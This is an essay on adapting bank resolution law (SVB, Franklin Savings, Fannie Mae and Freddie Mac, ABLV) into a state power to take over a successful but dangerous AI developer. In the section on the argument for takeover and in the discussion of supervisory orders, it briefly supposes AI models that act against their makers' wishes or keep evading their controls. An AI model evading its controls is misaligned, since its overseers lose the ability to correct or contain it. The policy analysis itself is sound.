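# Bank resolution as a model for state takeover of a successful but dangerous AI developer

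## How a failing bank is taken over, and the case for copying it

Bank resolution is a special legal procedure by which a public authority takes control of a failing bank and sells it, restructures it or winds it down while its essential services continue. In the United States this is the job of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and has been closing banks since the 1930s. Britain had no such procedure when the 2007–09 financial crisis began. The Banking Act 2009 created a permanent one and gave the job to the Bank of England. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed an international standard in 2011, and many other countries now have similar powers.

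Some writers on AI policy want governments to have a comparable power over the companies that build the most capable AI models. But by the time an authority takes over a bank, the owners have lost all or nearly all of their investment. The AI company that a government would most want to take over might be one of the most valuable firms in the world and still growing, with owners and staff determined to keep it. Bank resolution is a useful model only if it can also work for a company like that.

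### Why banks have their own failure law

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that take years to pay back. This works as long as only a few customers want their cash on the same day. If many do, the bank has to sell assets quickly, usually at a loss, and the first customers to withdraw get all their money back, but later ones may not. So a depositor who merely suspects that others are about to run has a good reason to run first, and if enough depositors do so, a bank that would otherwise have survived can fail.

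Bank failures also spread. Banks lend to one another and hold similar assets, so one bank's fire sale lowers the value of what the others own. Depositors who see a bank close also start to worry about their own.

Ordinary bankruptcy handles all this badly. It freezes claims on the firm while a court works out who gets what, which can take years. A furniture maker's suppliers can perhaps wait that long, but a bank's creditors are mostly its depositors, who need their money for next week's wages and rent. The Bank of England's guide to resolution, the Purple Book (2023), describes how governments in 2007–09 had to choose between letting big banks go into insolvency, which would have cut people off from their money and payments, and rescuing them. The British government rescued them with £137 billion of public money. The owners and lenders who had profited in good years escaped much of the loss,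 and investors learned to expect a rescue next time. That expectation works as a hidden subsidy to any bank that is large enough.

Resolution is supposed to be the third option. Ordinary insolvency law serves the firm, its creditors and its employees, but a resolution authority puts the stability of the financial system ahead of all of them, so it can interfere with private property in ways that a bankruptcy judge could not.

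### What happens before anything goes wrong

An authority may have only a weekend to act, so much of the useful work has to be done years earlier. Part of that work is writing living wills, officially called "resolution plans", which set out how a firm could be wound down or taken over without wider damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis, requires large banking groups to write them. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), each plan describes a strategy for an orderly resolution under bankruptcy law if the group falls into serious financial distress.

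That is only one of two kinds of plan that large US banks file, as Travis Hill (2025) explained in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* when he was the FDIC's acting chairman. The Dodd-Frank plan covers the whole group and focuses on keeping trouble from spreading. The second plan, required by the FDIC's own regulations, covers only the insured bank, assumes that the FDIC will take it over, and deals with practical matters, such as how fast the bank could fill a virtual data room (the online archive where bidders inspect its books) and whom FDIC staff should talk to when they arrive. Hill has argued that the written answers matter less than the bank's ability to produce them. A list of key employees in a filed plan may be out of date by the time anyone needs it, so it is more useful to the FDIC if the bank can produce an accurate list on the day it fails.

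The officials who read these plans disagree about their value. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), the two agencies found no shortcomings in May 2026 in the latest Dodd-Frank plans from the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign ones. Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026), he called the process "seriously flawed" and doubted that it added much. A month later the FDIC proposed to cut back its own separate rule. The proposal would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, put filers on a three-year cycle and end the agency's assessment of whether a plan is credible, according to the law firm Orrick's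 *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). The agencies' finding of no shortcomings is modest evidence that the plans would work, since none of the eight US groups has yet had to use one.

British practice puts more of the burden on the authority. The Bank of England has to draw up a resolution plan for every bank in the country, and it checks whether the larger ones could carry theirs out. They need enough resources to absorb losses, and they must be able to keep operating through a restructuring and communicate with officials and markets during it. If the Bank finds an obstacle and isn't satisfied with the firm's proposed remedy, it can order changes to the firm's operations or structure years before any crisis. The Bank also rehearses resolutions, and Ruth Smith, who runs its resolution work, writes in *Planning to fail* (2026)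 that exercises held with other authorities before 2023 helped it handle that year's failures.

Milder measures are available between planning and takeover. Supervisors can stop a weakening bank from paying dividends or giving bonuses to its senior managers. The bank itself can raise capital, persuade its bondholders to swap their debt for shares, or sell part of the business. According to Smith, a resolution power is useful partly because the prospect of its use pushes owners and creditors to try these options while they still can.

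### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), based in California, was the 16th largest bank in the United States, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Many of its customers were technology start-ups, and most of their money there was uninsured because it exceeded the FDIC's limit of $250,000 per depositor. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds, and its parent company announced that it was raising capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly a quarter of all the bank's deposits, according to the state regulator, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI, 2023).

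A takeover begins with an official finding of failure. For SVB, Clothilde Hewlett, commissioner of the state regulator DFPI, made this finding on Friday 10 March in the two-page *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). She found that the bank had closed on Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, had failed to cover payments due through the Federal Reserve, and was insolvent. She also wrote that it had been in "sound financial condition" until that Thursday, which seems generous to a bank that had just taken a $1.8 billion loss and was looking for new capital. But she didn't have to settle how sound SVB had been in February, because it could not pay its bills on Friday and that was easy to check.

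With the same signature, the commissioner took possession of the bank's property and business and appointed the FDIC as receiver, an official who takes over a failed firm to sell it or wind it up. (The other common form of official control is conservatorship, in which a conservator runs the firm to try to preserve it.) The shareholders had no vote, and no court held a hearing first.

The owners' loss did not need a separate decision either. In a receivership, shareholders are paid last, after depositors and all other creditors, and when a bank's debts exceed its assets, the money runs out before it reaches them. SVB's shares belonged to its parent company, SVB Financial Group, which filed for bankruptcy on 17 March. British law explicitly requires the Bank of England to cancel, transfer or dilute a bank's shares once the bank is no longer viable.

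The FDIC failed to sell SVB over the weekend, so it used a bridge bank, a temporary bank that an authority controls and uses to keep a failed bank's services running until it finds a buyer. It moved all deposits, insured and uninsured, into a new Silicon Valley Bridge Bank, and customers could access their money again on Monday 13 March. The government made an exception to the normal rules by paying uninsured depositors in full, because it feared runs elsewhere. The FDIC has since been recovering the cost from other banks through a special charge.

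Customers kept leaving after the bank reopened on Monday, and the business lost value every day that the FDIC held it. Hill calls this the "melting ice cube" problem and considers it typical of bridge banks and conservatorships. That spring's failures also left the FDIC owing the Federal Reserve $273 billion, which it took nearly nine months to repay. The penalty interest alone cost the FDIC's insurance fund about $1 billion. Hill concludes that planning for large regional banks should aim for a sale over the first weekend and treat a bridge bank as second best. The FDIC had ninety years of practice and was handling a fairly conventional business, yet it found it hard to hold the bank for two weeks without damaging it.

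On 26 March, sixteen days after the closure, the FDIC agreed to sell the bridge bank to First Citizens, a bank from North Carolina. First Citizens took on the deposits and bought about $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion. The FDIC kept roughly $90 billion of securities and other assets to dispose of separately.

The disputes over money came afterwards, and some continue. According to an FDIC notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency revises its loss estimate as it sells assets and pays claims, and will know the exact figure only when it closes the receivership. The biggest unknown is a lawsuit with SVB Financial Trust, the successor to the bankrupt parent company, over deposits the parent had held at its own bank. The FDIC's estimate allows for losing the full $1.71 billion. First Citizens keeps the bank whoever wins. Smith thinks legal challenges are also likely after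 a resolution in Britain, since investors lose so much, but she does not regard them as a risk to the resolution itself.

The Bank of England dealt with SVB's British subsidiary more quickly. Over the same weekend, it prepared one plan to put the subsidiary into an insolvency procedure and pay out its insured depositors, and another to sell it whole. By Monday morning, HSBC had bought the subsidiary for £1. The Bank wrote down the subsidiary's loss-absorbing debt in the process. Under the Banking Act, a transfer like this needs the consent of the buyer but not of the failing bank, its shareholders or its customers.

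### When a bank is too big to sell

Almost nobody could buy one of the largest banks in a weekend, and a government might not want anybody to. The plan for these banks is usually a bail-in, in which the authority cancels the shares and turns some of the bank's debt into new shares. The bank stays open while its ownership changes.

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 12 to bondholders, which leaves 8 for its shareholders. It then loses 10 on bad loans. Its assets are now worth 90 against debts of 92, so the shareholders' 8 is gone. The authority cancels the old shares and converts all of the bondholders' debt into new shares. The bank still has assets of 90 but now owes only the 80 to depositors. The former bondholders own the bank, and their shares are worth about 10, which is 2 less than they were owed.

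The legal test of whether this is fair to the bondholders compares it with what they would have received in an ordinary insolvency. A hurried sale might have raised only 85 for the assets. Depositors would have been first in line for their 80, leaving the bondholders 5, so they do better with shares worth 10. Under the "no creditor worse off" rule, nobody may lose more in resolution than in ordinary insolvency, and anybody who does is entitled to compensation. An independent valuation comes before the authority uses its powers, and the comparison with insolvency comes afterwards. The old shareholders get nothing either way, so they have no claim under this test.

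A bail-in works only if the bank has enough debt of the right kind to convert, so regulators make the largest banks issue it in advance. In Britain, under a policy in force since January 2026, a bank with more than £40 billion in assets should expect a bail-in plan. For a bank with between £25 billion and £40 billion, the Bank of England chooses between bail-in and sale. It may let a smaller bank go through a modified insolvency if the failure would have little effect beyond the bank's own customers. The Bank of England can also move unwanted assets to a separate company and sell them off slowly. As a last resort, the Treasury can take a bank into temporary public ownership.

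Whichever tool the authority picks, the bank needs services from other firms to keep operating. Many commercial contracts let one side end the contract if the other fails. If the company that runs a bank's computers did that on a Saturday, the bank could not reopen on Monday. The Banking Act therefore stops firms from ending a contract because the bank has entered resolution, as long as the bank keeps meeting its main obligations under that contract. The Bank of England can also suspend certain payments and termination rights for up to two business days.

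Taken apart, the system has nine features that another industry might borrow:

- a plan made in advance, by the firm, the authority or both
- a designated authority, with its legal powers and trained staff already in place
- a legal trigger, the event or finding that permits or requires the authority to act
- graded early measures, short of a takeover
- fast transfer of control, without the owners' consent
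- continuity of services for customers
- losses placed on the owners first
- court review after the event
- an exit by sale or wind-down, so that the state does not end up keeping the firm

In banking, these features depend on one another. A society can tolerate a seizure without a prior hearing because a court can award money later, and money is an adequate remedy largely because the owners of a failing bank have so little left to lose. Someone who copies one feature for use elsewhere can't assume that the others will also be present.

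### The argument for a similar power over AI developers

The proposals concern frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Advocates worry that such a company could produce a system able to help people make biological weapons or break into critical computer networks, or one that acts against its makers' wishes, and that the company would be unable or unwilling to deal with it in time. A government might then have days to act. With no procedure ready, it would have to improvise from emergency powers, lawsuits and informal pressure, as finance ministries did in 2008, and it could easily make things worse. It might cut off customers who rely on the company's models, drive away the few people who understand them, or create confusion in which someone steals the models' weights, the copyable files of numbers that make up a trained model. Advocates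 differ on the purpose of a takeover, which could be to halt dangerous work, to secure models and equipment, or to run the firm and keep it advancing under public control. Legislators designed bank resolution to keep services going, so it is least suited to a halt.

Set out as premises, the argument from banks to AI developers goes like this:

1. The firm can impose huge losses on outsiders. A bank does so when its failure spreads, an AI developer when its models do serious harm or fall into the wrong hands.
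2. Ordinary law is too slow. Courts work in months or years, and the damage could come within days.
3. A prepared authority can take control without destroying what is useful in the firm.
4. The owners have no fair complaint, because their stake is already gone.
5. The firm cannot or will not obstruct the takeover. A bank that has run out of cash can't open its doors without official help.
6. A visible event, such as a missed payment, fixes the moment to act.

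If all six premises hold, a government has good reason to prepare a takeover procedure for frontier developers, modeled on bank resolution. Premises 4 to 6 are doubtful for a successful developer, because its owners still have a fortune to lose, they and their staff can resist, and the company is still paying its bills.

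## What counts as failing

Authorities can find that a bank is failing, and so take it over, on any of several grounds. The bank may be insolvent, meaning its debts exceed its assets. It may be unable to pay what is due today, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. Or it may be taking risks that will probably make it fail later, even though it still pays its bills and its accounts look healthy.

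The AI developer that worries advocates of a takeover power might not be in any of these conditions, and would be dangerous because its product works. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is valuable to companies that want to repair their systems, but criminals would also want it to find flaws they can exploit. As the model improves, both the developer's revenue and the danger can increase.

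A firm's financial health and the danger it poses are therefore separate questions. In the table below, "dangerous" means the firm's ordinary business could seriously harm outsiders even if the firm never ran out of money.

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Financially sound** | An ordinary healthy bank or software company | A well-funded AI developer whose model can help people make biological weapons; a bank that launders money on a large scale and pays its bills |
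| **Financially failing** | SVB in March 2023; an AI start-up that runs out of money before it builds anything powerful | ABLV Bank of Latvia in February 2018, short of cash and accused of money laundering; an insolvent AI developer with dangerous model weights to sell |

Legislators designed bank resolution for failing firms (the bottom row), and the hardest case for AI is a rich developer with a dangerous model (the top right). But the line between failing and solvent is blurry. US officials have legally taken over financial firms that were solvent, or at least said they were. If the definition of "failing" is already that broad for banks, perhaps it could include such a developer.

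### The legal grounds for taking over a bank

US law has thirteen grounds for putting an insured bank into conservatorship or receivership, and any one of them is enough. They appear in the U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds* section. Some concern money: the bank owes more than it owns, for example, or will probably be unable to pay its debts, or has too little capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Others concern the way the bank behaves. An authority can take over a bank that:

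- is in an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business"
- has willfully violated a final cease-and-desist order, which is an official order to stop a practice
- has hidden its books, records or assets, or refused to show its records to an examiner
- has dissipated much of its assets or earnings by breaking the law or by unsafe practices
- has broken a law, or run itself unsafely, in a way that will probably weaken it or seriously harm its depositors or the deposit insurance fund
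- has a criminal conviction for money laundering or a related offense

The consent of the bank's board or shareholders is also a ground, and so is the loss of its deposit insurance.

A bank with plenty of capital can still be taken over if it locks out its examiners. Supervisors can't tell whether a bank is solvent without seeing its books, and a bank in good shape has little reason to hide them.

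The Comptroller of the Currency can appoint a conservator for a national bank on any of these grounds without notice or a hearing. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of conservator* section, the bank then has 20 days to sue, and a court can undo the appointment only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the bank's board or shareholders voted for the appointment, no court can review it.

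Another section, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, lists nearly the same grounds for taking over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Officials may act on any of these grounds, including misconduct. They are required to put a company into receivership and liquidate it only if, for 60 days, its debts have exceeded its assets or it has generally failed to pay its debts.

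The European Union and Britain use a shorter formula, "failing or likely to fail". Most of its legal definition is financial. A bank meets the test if its assets are worth less than its liabilities, if it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or if either will be true in the near future. Needing extraordinary public support also counts, with some exceptions. But a bank also meets the test if it breaches the conditions of its license badly enough to justify withdrawing the license. Those conditions cover the quality of its management as well as its capital, so European and British officials can also treat a bank as failing because of misconduct.

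Before using resolution powers, they must also conclude that nothing else is likely to rescue the bank in time and that resolution is in the public interest. A bank can therefore fail the viability test and still go into ordinary insolvency.

### Taking over firms that said they were solvent

Franklin Savings Association, a mortgage lender in Ottawa, Kansas, since 1889, adopted a much riskier strategy in 1981 under newer owners. By January 1990 it held $3.7 billion of high-risk securities, about 40% of its assets, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Franklin Savings Association v. Director, Office of Thrift Supervision* (1991). More than 70% of its deposits came through brokers, whose clients want the best insured interest rate and move their money quickly when another institution pays more. Franklin lost $9 million in the year to June 1989 and still paid its owners about $15 million in dividends.

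On 15 February 1990, the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then regulated savings and loan associations ("thrifts"), put Franklin into conservatorship. He found that its securities and brokered deposits made it unsafe, and that it would probably lose nearly all its capital. He also found violations or unsafe practices likely to weaken it or harm its depositors.

Franklin reported capital of $380 million and said that it was solvent and met every capital requirement. The director thought it should write off $472 million, which would have made its capital negative, though on his most optimistic view it was still worth $70 million. Both sides' accounting methods were acceptable under the normal rules. They disagreed about what would happen next, such as how many borrowers would default and what the securities would sell for in a bad market.

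A trial judge heard 25 witnesses over 18 days, found Franklin's experts more convincing and ordered the regulator to remove the conservator. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 1991. It held that the trial court should have looked only at the information the director had used and asked whether a reasonable person could have reached his conclusion. Disagreement among experts was not enough to overturn his decision. The appeals judges wrote that whether a thrift is unsafe is "largely a predictive judgment" and that Congress had left it to the regulator.

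They also deferred to him because, they reasoned, a conservator is a kind of guardian, and appointing one does not take the business away from its owner. But in July 1992 the regulator replaced the conservatorship with a receivership.

The government was still defending the seizure in 2005, by then against a claim for compensation. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, called Franklin's claim of solvency irrelevant because the regulator had seized the firm for operating unsafely. According to a footnote, Franklin did have a capital shortfall, but it appeared when the conservator wrote down assets on the regulator's instructions and dated the changes back to January 1990, the month before the takeover. The write-downs may well have been right, but the same regulator made the prediction, took over the firm and then ordered the accounting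 changes that confirmed the prediction.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were far bigger. These shareholder-owned companies with government charters buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments. In September 2008 they had $5.3 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities outstanding, as their regulator, James Lockhart, told the Senate. On 30 June that year, both had more capital than required, Fannie Mae by $9.4 billion and Freddie Mac by $2.7 billion, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which Lockhart ran.

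Ten weeks later, both companies were in conservatorship. Lockhart (2008), in *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, gave five reasons. The companies' condition was getting worse, and so were the markets they depended on. Their results and forecasts were poor. They could no longer raise capital or borrow on normal terms. And the country's mortgage market relied on them. Without new capital, he said, they would have had to stop taking on new business and sell assets into a weak market, which would have raised mortgage rates and increased their own losses.

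After the takeover, Lockhart classified the companies as undercapitalized as of 30 June, using a power to downgrade firms that passed the numerical tests. Franklin's official label also came only after its seizure.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court said that both companies had "remained solvent" when the crisis hit, though many people feared that they would default. Those fears were reasonable, and Lockhart's forecast was sound. The companies lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. By mid-2012 they had drawn more than $187 billion from the Treasury, $26 billion of which they used to pay it dividends.

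The shareholders kept their shares in 2008, but the conservator stopped their dividends, and the Treasury received the right to buy up to 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all of the companies' net worth above a small reserve went to the Treasury each quarter. The companies then recovered and paid the Treasury about $200 billion over four years, at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old terms.

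Shareholders sued over the 2012 change. The Supreme Court dismissed their claim that the FHFA had exceeded its powers, because the law forbids courts to interfere with what the agency does as conservator. The FHFA may also act in its own best interests, which the justices took to include those of the public, even where this is bad for the company. (The shareholders did win a separate argument about the president's power to fire the agency's director, and the case went back to the lower courts to decide what, if anything, that was worth to them.)

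*Collins* did not settle whether officials may take over a solvent company against its will, because both boards had consented and nobody had put that question to the Court. Most boards would have consented in their position, since Lockhart presented his findings to them together with the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary, and the statute protects directors from shareholder lawsuits if they consent in good faith.

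Only Lockhart's fifth reason, the country's dependence on the two companies, resembles the argument about AI, because it concerned what outsiders would lose. But a company's importance is not among the statutory grounds, however dangerous it might be to leave the company alone. Lockhart could act because he also had evidence that investors had abandoned both firms.

### A bank brought down by an accusation

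US authorities accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of large-scale money laundering. On 13 February 2018, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, issued a finding against the bank and proposed a special measure under the USA PATRIOT Act. Customers fled, and the managers couldn't raise enough cash even though central banks had offered emergency loans (Koranyi and Gelzis, 2018, *ECB pulls the plug on Latvia's failing ABLV Bank*).

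Ten days after the accusation, the European Central Bank (ECB) determined that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The bank did not have enough cash available to cover the withdrawals it would face before Latvia's deposit guarantee fund began to pay out (ECB, 2018). Because the ECB based its finding on this shortage, it did not need to decide whether the bank had laundered money.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU's resolution authority, then decided that resolving ABLV was not in the public interest, so no European resolution authority ever took control of the bank. The Board left ABLV to be wound up under Latvian law and its subsidiary under Luxembourg law. WealthBriefingAsia reported that shareholders voted for voluntary liquidation on 26 February.

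ABLV's alleged misconduct was a danger to outsiders, but it led to the bank's closure only because depositors could withdraw their money within days. A similar accusation might not bring down an AI developer, because its customers don't keep their savings there. If officials announced that its newest model could break into well-defended networks, some customers would be alarmed, but others would conclude that it was the best model on the market.

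### Could similar grounds reach a developer that breaks no rule?

A legislature that applied the conduct grounds from banking law to frontier developers would first have to create a supervisor, examiners with a right to enter, and a power to issue binding orders, because the grounds depend on all three. A developer that hid its test results or ignored a final order could then lose control of its business, however rich it was.

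Suppose a developer lets the examiners in, reports its results accurately and obeys every order. It then trains a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, without breaking any law. The only conduct-based ground left for a takeover is an "unsafe or unsound condition", which does not require a violation.

In banking, "unsafe" has a fairly narrow meaning. The Tenth Circuit explained in the Franklin case that a thrift is unsafe when its operations create unacceptable risks to its depositors' funds. Most of the other conduct grounds for takeover also concern the bank's own finances. But an AI developer can endanger millions of people who have never done business with it while its investors do very well. To cover that danger, a legislature would have to write a new definition that includes risks to the public, and a century of banking practice would be little help in deciding how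 much risk is too much.

One ground in the US list, a conviction for money laundering or a related offense, does concern harm to outsiders, and it applies even to a bank with healthy finances. But a conviction can take years, and ABLV had none when its customers rushed to withdraw their money. That is too slow for an advocate of AI takeovers, who is worried about a timescale of days.

The courts' deference to bank regulators might not carry over either. In the Franklin case, the Tenth Circuit stressed that neither side disputed the basic figures. Thrifts filed regular financial reports that examiners checked, and the two sides disagreed only about whether too much of Franklin's money came through brokers. With an AI model, the government and the developer might disagree about the facts themselves, such as whether the model can give useful help to a weapon maker or merely repeats what is in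 textbooks. Bank supervisors also have a long record of failed banks to learn from. An official who predicts that a model will cause a catastrophe would have few or no precedents to go on, and judges might reasonably want to hear the developer's experts.

A legislature could avoid some of this by making disobedience the trigger. The supervisor would order the developer to stop training a model or to improve its security, and the state would take over only if the company willfully refused. Judges could review the order first, and a refusal is much easier to prove than a future disaster. A developer that complied would keep its business, and the state would not need to take it over if the supervisor only wanted to halt dangerous work.

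An order would not help with a company that tries to obey it and can't. The company might be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service away from its model weights, or to understand why a model keeps evading its controls. The Tenth Circuit described conservatorship as a remedy for owners who are "unable or unwilling" to manage the assets properly. An order can expose unwilling owners, but to cover those who are unable, the law would still need a ground for takeover based on the danger itself, and banking law doesn't provide one ready-made.

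### Proposals that wait for insolvency

Some writers avoid the problem by leaving successful developers alone. They want the state to prepare for an AI company running out of money.

The most detailed plan is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* by New Consensus, an American think tank that expects the AI boom to end in a crash. It would create a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", with powers similar to those the FDIC has over banks. A council of agency heads would decide in advance which technology companies the system covered, based on each company's size, its ties to the financial system, how easily its customers could switch to another supplier, and whether hospitals, banks, energy companies or government agencies depend on it.

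If a designated company were "failing or likely to fail", FDIC-Tech would put it into conservatorship, remove its managers and keep its services running. It could stop anyone from deleting or transferring code, data and model weights, and could override contracts that require the company to destroy data when it becomes insolvent. It would take all the equity and leave the shareholders with nothing. A formula that ignores expected growth would set any purchase price.

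The company would not go back to private owners. A failed AI lab would become a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a mandate to work on safety and give researchers access to its models. A failed data-center operator would become a public utility selling computing power. Premiums from the designated companies and a tax on advanced chips and large training runs would help pay for this.

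None of the criteria for designation or takeover is based on what a model can do. The plan takes danger into account only in its premiums, with companies that have the most dangerous models or the worst safety records paying some of the highest. So a profitable developer with a dangerous model might pay higher premiums, but FDIC-Tech would have no power to take it over.

New Consensus's defense of the plan is also weak for a company that is merely "likely to fail", whose shares may still be worth a great deal. In the part about banks, it argues that a takeover is not the seizure of a profitable enterprise, because the shareholders of a failed bank have already lost everything and the only question is what to do with what is left. That is a good argument about an insolvent company, but the proposal names Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as its model for conservatorship, and they were solvent when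 officials took them over.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a simpler proposal. They doubt that either company will ever be sustainably profitable, arguing that new models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If investors come to agree and the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over. Product development would move to something like the national laboratories, and the computing side would run like a regulated water or power utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would be paid like civil servants.

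Schneier and Sanders want the state to step in and run the companies because the products are useful and the public would miss them. They see safety work as one of the benefits of public ownership. They are not trying to stop a company from building something too powerful, because they consider the pursuit of artificial general intelligence fanciful.

If the state waits until an AI developer fails financially, taking it over is easier for the same reasons that taking over a bank is. The owners have little left to defend, and anyone can check whether the company missed a payment, so the public doesn't have to trust a secret assessment of what a model can do. A government that acts only after a collapse also can't easily use the power to punish a successful company it dislikes.

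It also deals with a serious danger in the bottom right corner of the table. A failed developer's most valuable asset might be its model weights, and New Consensus worries that a foreign rival could buy them cheaply in an ordinary bankruptcy. A company running out of money may also cut its security staff first, since they bring in no revenue. A prepared authority could protect the weights while it decided what to do with the rest of the company.

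But an authority that can take over a developer only once it is insolvent may act too late against one that is both successful and dangerous. A developer whose models lead the field can usually find customers and investors, so the authority will tend to take over the laggards first. If the leader does eventually go bankrupt, its models may long since have caused the harm that a takeover was supposed to prevent.

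### Losing billions without failing

A developer's financial condition can also be hard to classify. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it received. Yet Schneier and Sanders recall that a few months earlier, its plan to sell shares to the public had prompted talk of a trillion-dollar valuation.

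A loss of that size does not make a company insolvent. A developer with $60 billion in cash that loses $11 billion a quarter can carry on for a little over five quarters, and selling another $50 billion of new shares would extend that by more than a year. Whether it is failing depends mostly on whether investors keep funding it, and they are betting on profits that may be years away. US banking law treats losses in a similar way. Regulators can take over a bank because of heavy losses only if it also has no reasonable prospect of restoring its capital without federal help.

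Investors can change their minds quickly. Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion in May 2008, but by the end of August it could not raise capital without the Treasury's help. A frontier developer could move from the top row of the table to the bottom in a similar time, even if its models stayed the same.

If the law let officials take over a developer that was "likely to fail", they could point to a $10.9 billion quarterly loss and say that the money would soon run out. Under the kind of review that Franklin received, a court would ask only whether a reasonable person could agree. Officials whose real worry was the developer's model might find this much easier than proving that the model was dangerous. But they would be using a financial test for a purpose it doesn't fit, and they couldn't use it to take over a profitable developer with the same model.

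## What owners stand to lose and how they respond

Shareholders own whatever is left after a company has paid its debts. If the debts exceed the assets, the shares are worth nothing, but limited liability means the shareholders don't have to make up the difference, so the lenders lose it instead.

Shares therefore work like an option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price with no obligation to do so. Shareholders can in effect buy the company's assets by paying off its debts, and they walk away if the debts are larger than the assets. An option gains value as the outcome becomes more uncertain, because its holder keeps the gains from good outcomes while someone else absorbs the losses from bad ones.

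### Why a nearly insolvent bank gambles

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 98. Its managers find an investment with an even chance of leaving the bank with assets of 110 or 85.

| | Assets | Depositors get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Gamble succeeds | 110 | 98 | 12 |
| Gamble fails | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Average result of the gamble | 97.5 | 91.5 | 6 |

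The gamble loses 2.5 on average, so nobody who owned the whole bank and owed nothing would take it. But it triples the owners' expected payoff, from 2 to 6, at the expense of the depositors or whoever insures them. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Lenders who expected this would normally demand more interest or withdraw their money. Insured depositors have no need to, so a bank in trouble can keep raising money to gamble with.

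The usual evidence comes from American thrifts in the 1980s. They had promised savers low fixed rates and lent the money out for years at slightly higher ones, as the Eleventh Circuit's *Biscayne Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1983) explains. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, savers moved their money elsewhere and the thrifts had to borrow at market rates to fund their old loans. Hundreds became insolvent but stayed open, partly because their insurance fund couldn't afford to close them all. Congress gave them more freedom to invest, and many used insured deposits to grow quickly into commercial property and other risky ventures. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. It is hard to say how much of that came from deliberate gambling, since fraud and falling property prices also caused large losses.

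### An insolvent thrift whose owners sued

The owners of Biscayne Federal, a Miami thrift, fought hard, although the owners of a failed bank are supposed to have too little left to be worth a fight. The thrift's debts had exceeded its assets since July 1982, and by April 1983 the gap was $30 million. Its majority shareholder, the company Kaufman & Broad, had spent twenty months negotiating with the regulator over ways to raise capital.

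On 6 April 1983, the regulator put Biscayne into receivership. The thrift and Kaufman & Broad sued within hours. Six days later a judge barred the receiver from selling the assets, and in September, after a trial, the judge ruled that the business should go back to its shareholders. The judge found that the regulator's staff had deliberately misled the owners about a plan to sell branches, and called their conduct "outrageous". The Eleventh Circuit reversed before the end of the year. Biscayne had admitted that it was insolvent, and insolvency was a legal ground for receivership. The appeals judges held that courts could not inquire any further.

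The lawsuit makes sense if the owners' shares are treated as an option on Biscayne's recovery. Lower interest rates or new capital might still have rescued Biscayne, and the receivership took that chance away from the owners. Their suit tied up the assets for more than seven months. The appeals court could end the dispute easily because both sides agreed on the decisive fact, but the owners of a thriving AI developer would not concede a comparable one.

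### What resistance is worth to a developer's owners

Suppose a government tries to take over a developer worth V and offers its owners compensation of C. If they give in, they receive C. If they resist, they have a probability q of keeping the company, and otherwise they still receive C. Their expected payoff from resisting is qV + (1 − q)C, which exceeds C by

**q(V − C)**

The owners' incentive to resist a takeover depends heavily on how the law sets compensation. If the company is worth $900 billion and resistance has a 20% chance of success, resisting is worth up to $180 billion to the owners when they would get no compensation. It is worth up to $90 billion if the government offers $450 billion, and nothing if it offers the full value.

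The formula sets an upper limit on what owners would rationally spend. A long fight could drive away customers and staff, leaving the owners with a less valuable company even if they won. Large groups of shareholders also have trouble sharing the cost, since each would prefer the others to pay.

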